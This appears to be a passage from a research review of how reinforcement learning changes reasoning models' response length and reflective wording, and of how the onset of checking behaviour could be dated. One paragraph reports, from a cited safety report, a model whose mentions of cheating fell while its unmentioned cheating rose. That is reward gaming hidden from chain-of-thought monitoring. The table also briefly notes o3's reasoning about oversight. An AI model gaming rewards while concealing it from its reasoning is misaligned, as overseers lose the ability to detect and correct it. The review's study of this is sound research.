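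According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Alibaba's GSPO keeps the division by response length, but there it tends to shorten responses, because correct responses dominate the updates and the division favours short correct ones. The same term could therefore have lengthened R1-Zero's responses and shortened those behind the GSPO curves. *DAPO* avoids the issue within each group by weighting all tokens equally.

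### Shortening responses on purpose

Another way to separate length from behaviour is to force the length down and see what goes with it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's responses. A right answer starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with −1. The system then subtracts a penalty for exceeding a target length:

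penalty = λ × (length / target − 1)

With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ at its starting value of 0.1, a right answer of 12,000 tokens earns 0.8. Rewards can't fall below −1, so length doesn't lower the reward for a wrong answer any further. Like Moonshot AI's length reward for Kimi k1.5, the penalty mostly serves to score shorter right answers above longer ones. λ rises when responses are too long on average and falls when they are short enough.

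Mean length on AIME 2024 and 2025 fell from about 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Li and colleagues counted three groups of words as it fell. The rates per 1,000 tokens below come from dividing their counts by the mean lengths.

| Words | Count before | Count after | Per 1,000 tokens before | Per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking, such as "recheck" and "wait" | 9.38 | 3.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
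| Planning, such as "first" and "step" | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| Summarising, such as "so" and "therefore" | 63.5 | about 26 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The model's use of rethinking words fell by 61%, but its output also became 63% shorter, so the share of rethinking words in the text barely changed. The lower count alone therefore doesn't show that training singled out reflection for removal. Planning words were the only group to become noticeably rarer per token.

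Accuracy went from 31.4% to 30.4% on AIME 2024 and from 23.1% to 24.6% on AIME 2025. With 32 attempts per problem, neither change is distinguishable from chance. The model lost more than half of its rechecking, and more than half of everything else, with no measurable change in accuracy on these problems.

Li and colleagues also shortened the responses of a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. With an 8,000-token target, its average score over four competitions fell from 75.5% to 70.1%. They didn't report word counts for that model.

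In the smaller model's run, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by about step 450, yet responses stayed short. Short correct responses still earned the full reward, so nothing pushed the model to lengthen them again. A length curve can therefore reflect a pressure that has almost disappeared by the checkpoint being examined.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) targeted reflection more directly in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*. They used a language model to sort the steps of each chain of thought into those that made progress and those that reviewed earlier work. They then deleted reviews that led to no progress or came near the end. This cut the average chain from 6,468 tokens to 4,439 and the average number of reviews from 16.8 to 4.5.

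To test the deletions, the researchers gave the chains to a 7-billion-parameter model and asked it for the answers. It was right 98.95% of the time with full chains, 93.70% with chains whose reviews had been deleted, and 73.60% with chains cut to that same shorter length without regard to content. Deleting reviews therefore lowered accuracy far less than cutting the same amount of text this second way. The test partly measures how much of the answer each version reveals, so it can't show that the deleted reviews were useless to the model that wrote them.

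The same model's average response length fell from 8,134 tokens to 4,660 after training on pruned chains, followed by preference training and RL with a length penalty. Accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 59.72% to 60.95%. Yuan and colleagues report that responses on AIME 2024 used "wait", "but" and "check" less often and "therefore" more often. Because the model went through three kinds of training, the final result doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

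#### A reported rate that can't be right

In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the frequency of reflective words relative to response length, a measure that most of the published curves lack. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on logic puzzles in two runs, one with puzzles written by people and one with variations that AI agents developed from them. Using DeepSeek's list of ten words, they found 27.80 reflective tokens per 100 response tokens for the agents' puzzles and 17.57 for the original ones. They conclude that the extra reflection isn't just a result of longer responses.

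Neither figure is believable as a rate. At 27.80 per 100 tokens, more than one token in four would be "wait", "but", "check" or another word on the list. Training responses to the agents' puzzles reached about 3,300 tokens, so a response of that length would contain around 900 such words. Ordinary mathematical text couldn't contain that many and still make sense.

The conclusion depends on the unit of these numbers. If the unit is 1,000 tokens, the agents' puzzles still led to 58% more reflection per token. If the numbers are counts per response, which would fit the paper's description of them elsewhere as raw frequencies, the result reverses. Responses to the original puzzles ended at about 1,200 tokens, so the rates would be roughly 0.8 per 100 tokens for the agents' puzzles and 1.5 for the originals. These rates are approximate because the word counts come from a separate validation set,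 but the gap is wide enough to make the published comparison unusable until someone corrects the unit.

The length and accuracy results from the two runs don't depend on that unit. With the original puzzles, training responses shrank from about 2,400 tokens to 1,200, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. With the agents' puzzles, responses grew from about 2,150 tokens to 3,300, and accuracy reached 17.3%. The base model, algorithm and number of steps were the same, so changing the puzzles was enough to make responses grow instead of shrink.

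## What the cases share, where they differ, and what can be dated

The table compares the main runs, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). In the column on mid-run changes, "None" means only that the developer disclosed no changes.

| Run | Size | Starting point | Horizontal axis | Length shown | Behaviour counted | Mid-run changes | Intermediate checkpoints released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
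| OpenAI o1 | undisclosed | undisclosed | compute, logarithmic, no units | no | no | none | no |
| OpenAI o3 | undisclosed | undisclosed | compute, logarithmic | no | reasoning about oversight, in a later study | none | no |
| Kimi k1.5 (smaller internal model) | undisclosed | cold start | about 150 iterations | mean and 95th percentile | no | none | no |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | cold start | 170 steps, first and last scores only | no | no | none | no |
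| GSPO comparison | 30B | cold start | compute, no numbers | no | no | new problems and a higher length limit, undated | none known |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | base model | 10,400 steps | yes | ten reflective words | length cap doubled near step 8,200 | no |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 7B and 32B | base model | up to 1,200 steps | yes | only the length of reflective responses | 32B model moved to hard problems after step 1,100 | none known |
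| *DAPO* | 32B | base model | steps | yes | no, examples only | none | none known |
| STILL-3-Zero-32B | 32B | base model | steps | yes | keyword ratio | length limit raised in stages | none known |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | ten models, 0.5B to 32B | base models | iterations | yes, with the share cut off | four labelled behaviours | none | none known |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (mathematics) | 7B | base model trained on some long reasoning | 2,000 steps | in trial runs | no | none | yes |

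No run in the table has both a published count of checking behaviour and public checkpoints from during training. DeepSeek, Chen and colleagues, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* all counted reflective words or behaviours, but outsiders can't recount them partway through those runs with better labels. Ai2 released checkpoints for its RL-Zero models but didn't publish such a count. Outsiders could still make one, so the Olmo run is probably the best one for dating when checking appears.

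The starting point matters less than the table suggests. The cold-started models had been trained on long reasoning before their first plotted point, but most of the base models used for zero RL already reflected occasionally. Mistral-Small-24B is the clearest exception.

The column on mid-run changes is the least reliable. DeepSeek disclosed the change to R1-Zero's length cap eight months after its first report on the run, so the entries of "none" for other runs may also need correcting later.

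### Two histories behind the same curves

Even complete accuracy and length curves can't show when a behaviour first appeared. Two hypothetical models could both start RL with 40% accuracy and 2,000-token responses.

In history A, every response gets steadily longer until all of them have 8,000 tokens, and accuracy rises to 64%. In history B, the model picks up a checking routine. A response that uses the routine has 12,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while the others stay at 2,000 tokens and 40%. The routine spreads steadily from none of the responses to 60% of them. If s is the share of responses that use it:

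mean length = 2,000 + 10,000 × s

accuracy = 40% + 40% × s

| Progress through the run | A: length of every response | B: share using the routine | Mean length in both | Accuracy in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 0% | 2,000 | 40% |
| 25% | 3,500 | 15% | 3,500 | 46% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 30% | 5,000 | 52% |
| 75% | 6,500 | 45% | 6,500 | 58% |
| 100% | 8,000 | 60% | 8,000 | 64% |

Both curves match at every step in the two histories, so a plot of accuracy against length, like the one for Kimi k1.5, would match too, with a slope of 4 points per 1,000 tokens.

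A sudden jump in the curves wouldn't show which history happened, because the curves would look the same whether the routine spread in a burst at step 680 or, in a version of history A, all responses lengthened in a burst at that step. Even if history A were correct, we wouldn't know whether the model checks its work. The extra 6,000 tokens could be algebra, or the model could have been checking since the first step and just become wordier.

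#### Data that would separate them

**Length distributions.** In history A, the lengths of all the responses shift together. In history B, the responses split into a group at 2,000 tokens and a group at 12,000, and no response is ever 5,000 tokens long, the mean that both curves show at the halfway point. Real responses vary more than this, but a distribution that splits in two should still look different from one that shifts as a whole.

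A single percentile would also separate the histories, but it would give a misleading date. In history B, the routine spreads at a constant pace, yet the 95th percentile jumps from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens 8% of the way through the run, when the routine reaches 5% of responses. The median makes the same jump 83% of the way through, when the routine passes 50% of responses.

**Per-problem results** separate the histories only if the model uses the routine on some problems and not others. If, in history B, it ends up always using the routine on 60% of problems and never on the rest, accuracy rises to 80% on those problems and stays at 40% on the others. In history A, accuracy could rise to 64% on every problem. But the same would happen in history B if the model used the routine on a random 60% of its attempts at each problem.

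Recording the length and correctness of each response together would be more informative. Halfway through history B, 16 attempts at each of 30 problems would include about 144 responses with the routine and 336 without it. The 40-point gap in accuracy between them would be about nine times its standard error. History A would have no such gap. The comparison should use responses to the same problem, since a model that used the routine mainly on easier problems would show a gap even if checking had no effect on accuracy.

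**Labelled responses.** Long responses can also be rambling, as Mistral-7B's were, so a person or a program has to read them and label the checks. A researcher couldn't say that the group at 12,000 tokens had learned to check without those labels.

### How far behaviour counts help

The share of responses that contain a check is also an average, so plotting it would not show whether the change on each problem is gradual or abrupt. A steady rise from 0 to 60% could mean that the model is gradually checking more often on every problem, or that it is switching from never checking to always checking on one problem after another.

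Counts also depend on which behaviours the model puts into words. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to cheating became 61% rarer during a small run that trained on the chain of thought, while the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Reasoning behaviours can also appear without the words usually associated with them. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, labelled behaviours rose for DeepSeek-Math-7B while reflective words stayed rare. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites another reproduction of R1-Zero in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without adopting the "Wait, wait" tone.

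#### A stricter definition of an "aha moment"

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the most systematic search for changes of strategy. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. GPT-4o then judged whether each checkpoint's responses changed strategy partway through. The main mathematics run alone produced 320,000 responses, from eight attempts at each of 500 problems at 20 checkpoints and four temperatures.

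They count an "aha moment" for a particular problem at a particular checkpoint only if three conditions hold:

- the model rarely solved the problem at any earlier checkpoint;
- it rarely changed strategy on that problem at any earlier checkpoint;
- at this checkpoint, responses with a change of strategy are right more often than responses overall.

This definition gives a date for each problem, which no aggregate curve can do, but events that met all three conditions were extremely rare, so there was almost nothing to date. About 6.3% of responses contained a change of strategy, and that share did not grow with training.

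The result may reflect these runs more than RL in general. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only 4 points on MATH-500 over 950 steps, and the Llama model gained 8, so there was little improvement for new strategies to explain. The prompts encouraged reconsideration, which could have raised the starting rate. The pipeline recorded a change of strategy only if it first found certain cues in the text, so it could have missed changes that were worded differently.

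The third condition is also hard to meet for a model that changes strategy mainly when its current approach is failing. Its responses that include a change of strategy would be less accurate than average even if some of the changes led to a correct answer that the model would otherwise have missed.

#### Checking the steps instead of the words

A program can verify the reasoning itself if the task is formal enough. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on ScaleLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles in which the model must pick the one statement that follows from a list of facts and rules. They extracted every plain assertion from 1,768 correct responses and tested each one with a theorem prover. The responses averaged 50.5 assertions, and 94.6% of the assertions followed from the facts.

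The audit covers one trained checkpoint and measures valid steps, not self-checking. But with saved checkpoints, a similar program could count how often a response derives the same statement twice. This would measure one form of rechecking without relying on words such as "wait".

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks a model's internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, across RL checkpoints. It found 13 features whose reasoning scores were indistinguishable from zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end, and concludes that RL built these behaviours from scratch. The scores are direct evidence of change between the early and final checkpoints, but a score indistinguishable from zero does not establish that a feature was absent.

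### A few decisions that recover most of the gain

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., October 2026) suggests that reflective words themselves contribute little to the improvement in accuracy. If so, the date when they became common matters much less than it would if they produced that improvement.

The researchers applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. The RL model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. They then had the base model write new responses with occasional help from the RL model. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL model's choice, and the base model generated all the other tokens.

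The choices differed at about 4% of tokens. Borrowing only those tokens raised accuracy to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. The table compares this with simpler interventions.

| How the response was produced | Pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | – |
| "Wait" forced at fixed places | 4.48% | none |
| "Alright" forced as the first word | 13.23% | 35% |
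| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.74% | 51% |
| The RL model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

Starting responses with "Alright" recovered a third of the gain, although the word contains no mathematics or checking. Forcing "Wait" cut accuracy by more than half. One variant inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the RL model used the word nearly that often.

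Zhang and colleagues also examined the borrowed tokens in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re", but some of the pauses mattered. In one response, the RL model's "Wait" came just after a total and led into a check for double counting. Whether a "Wait" helps seems to depend on where it appears, which a word count doesn't record.

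The base model borrowed about 250 tokens per response, or 4% of the average 6,217, so "a few decisions" needs some qualification. Every borrowed token also changed what the base model wrote next, and responses became nearly twice as long as its usual 3,248 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a small share of choices can redirect a response, but not that each borrowed token improved it separately.

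Borrowing also recovered most of the gain on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B (88.6%) and Llama-3.2-3B (86.5%). The researchers tested the opening word and the "Wait" rules only on the 4-billion-parameter model, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens. Their rules for inserting "Wait" were fixed, so a learned rule for where to pause might do better. The base model's score also varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated evaluations, which makes the difference between 13.23% and 14.74% uncertain.

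The study's main limitation for dating these changes is that it used a single RL checkpoint, from step 460. The model could have learned to open with "Alright" in the first 50 steps and learned the more valuable token choices much later. Repeating the experiment with tokens taken from each earlier checkpoint would show how the gain built up.

### Learning when to try again

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, offer a theory of self-reflection that divides it into two skills. The model writes a candidate answer, then decides whether to accept it or try again. Three probabilities describe the process:

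- p, the chance that an attempt is right;
- a, the chance that the model accepts a right answer;
- r, the chance that it rejects a wrong one.

If the model can keep trying, and every attempt has the same chance of success, then:

accuracy = p × a / (1 − p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × r)

Suppose the model always accepts right answers, so a = 1. With p = 20% and no rejections, accuracy is 20%. If the model learns to reject half of its wrong answers, accuracy rises to 33%, although its attempts are no better. Accuracy would also reach 33% if the model never rejected anything and p rose from 20% to 33%. Telling better judgement from better first attempts therefore requires the three probabilities, because either improvement can produce the same accuracy curve.

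The theory predicts that RL teaches the decision to retry better than supervised training does. A reward for the final answer applies equally to the tokens of the solution and to that decision. Many recipes also penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy. This penalty adds up over every token, so it restrains a solution of several hundred tokens much more than a brief decision. Zhao and colleagues argue that supervised training resembles the penalty without the reward, so it teaches models to write reflective text without teaching them when to reject an answer.

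To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers and vice versa, then gave it 100 problems in each of several other sizes. The table compares RL with supervised training on examples that contained reflection.

| Digits in the two numbers | RL | Supervised training with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 | 92% | 94% |
| 3 × 6 | 90% | 49% |
| 3 × 7 | 72% | 4% |
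| 3 × 8 | 53% | 1% |
| 3 × 9 | 34% | 0% |

The RL model still rejected 40 to 60% of its wrong answers on unfamiliar sizes, while the supervised model's rejection rate fell almost to zero on the harder sizes. This is good evidence that two models can both write reflective text but use it very differently.

The paper's conclusion that decisions explain most of the gap is less certain. On the hardest problems, the RL model's first attempts were right just under 20% of the time and its final answers 34% of the time, so retrying added at least 14 points. The supervised model scored 0%, so up to 20 points of the 34-point gap could come from the RL model's better first attempts.

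The theory also leaves out some features of real training, including the limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. The penalty for drifting can't be essential to longer responses, because Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses lengthened more without it. The researchers identified decisions partly from phrases such as "Let me recompute", so their estimates share a weakness with word counts. Multiplication is also unusually well suited to retrying, since a model can respond to a possible error by repeating the same procedure.

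The experiment compares finished models, so it doesn't show when the decision skill appeared. But researchers can estimate all three probabilities at any saved checkpoint. If r rose from 5% to 50% between steps 200 and 400 while p stayed flat, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned to catch its mistakes than an increase in how often it writes "wait".

### What the records can date

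The easiest events to place in time are changes that the developers made and disclosed, such as R1-Zero's new length cap and Moonshot AI's switch to hard problems.

The records give only a latest possible date for a behaviour's first occurrence, because an earlier one could always turn up in responses that nobody has read. For R1-Zero's "wait", that latest date is before RL began.

Labelling responses throughout a run, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* does for Mistral-Small-24B, gives an approximate date for the spread of a behaviour. The date depends on the share of responses that must show the behaviour before it counts as common. In history B, the routine reaches 10% of responses 17% of the way through the run and 50% of responses 83% of the way through, and either threshold could be used.

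None of the developers in the table measured when checking began to raise accuracy, although the experiment on o3's sensitivity to graders shows that researchers can intervene at successive checkpoints of a large model.

The order of two events is sometimes clearer than their dates. For example, most of R1-Zero's gain on AIME came before its use of "wait" spiked, regardless of whether the spike began just before or just after the length cap changed.

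### Whether small open runs predict frontier models

Most of the labelled evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. This evidence would be more useful if the same order of events held for frontier models, but their developers rarely publish comparable evidence.

Some orderings should hold at any model size because the training loop imposes them. RL can reinforce a behaviour only after the model has produced it. If the checker reads only text inside answer tags, the model has to use the tags before it can get any reward for correct mathematics. Models also tend to reach high accuracy on easy problems before hard ones, as R1-Zero did.

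Some experiments support this too. Accuracy and response length rose together in open runs at 7 and 32 billion parameters and in R1-Zero at 671 billion, and reflection appeared before RL in base models across that range. In the ScaleLogic experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the puzzle rules from simple "if-then" statements to ones that also involved "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the proof length required about twice as many training steps with the simplest rules and about six times as many with the richest. The order of difficulty was the same for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model on the three levels tested, although two of those levels were almost tied.

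That is an ordering of tasks by difficulty, but the timing of behaviours was much less stable in the same experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an even mix of proof depths, long responses appeared much later with a maximum depth of 24 than with 20. When they introduced deeper proofs gradually, long responses appeared at similar steps for every depth. The model and algorithm were the same throughout, so the choice of training problems alone changed when long responses appeared. A frontier developer's training mix will differ from an open one far more than these mixes differed from each other.

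Model size can also change which behaviour becomes dominant. *Echo Chamber* (2025) compares models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same mixtures of data. During RL, each model converged on one of the answer formats in its pretraining data. The smaller models mostly converged on the format of TinyGSM, a dataset of short programs, while the larger ones tended to prefer solutions in ordinary language. A researcher who had seen only the smaller models would have predicted the wrong format for models less than seven times as large. The step from 8 billion parameters to R1-Zero's 671 billion is much bigger, at 84-fold.

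Small runs also sometimes give different results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that verification and enumeration became much more common in Llama-3.1-8B, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no increase in changes of strategy in their runs, which included a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The two teams counted different behaviours on different problems and may have started from different versions of the model. Either result could better predict what happens in a frontier run.

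Cold starts make the comparison harder still, because a frontier model that has already learned from examples to check its work can't repeat the order seen in zero RL, where checking spreads during the run. Its RL stage may refine when it checks, or remove checks that waste tokens, as Toggle did for K2 Thinking. Frontier RL also mixes mathematics with programming, agent tasks and several levels of reasoning effort, so a behaviour could spread at different times in each.

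The orderings imposed by the training loop are therefore the safest findings to carry over to other models, and step numbers are the least safe. It is still unknown whether frontier models usually gain most of their accuracy before checking becomes common. R1-Zero is the only very large model in the table with evidence on this, and that evidence is limited to the word "wait" in a single run.
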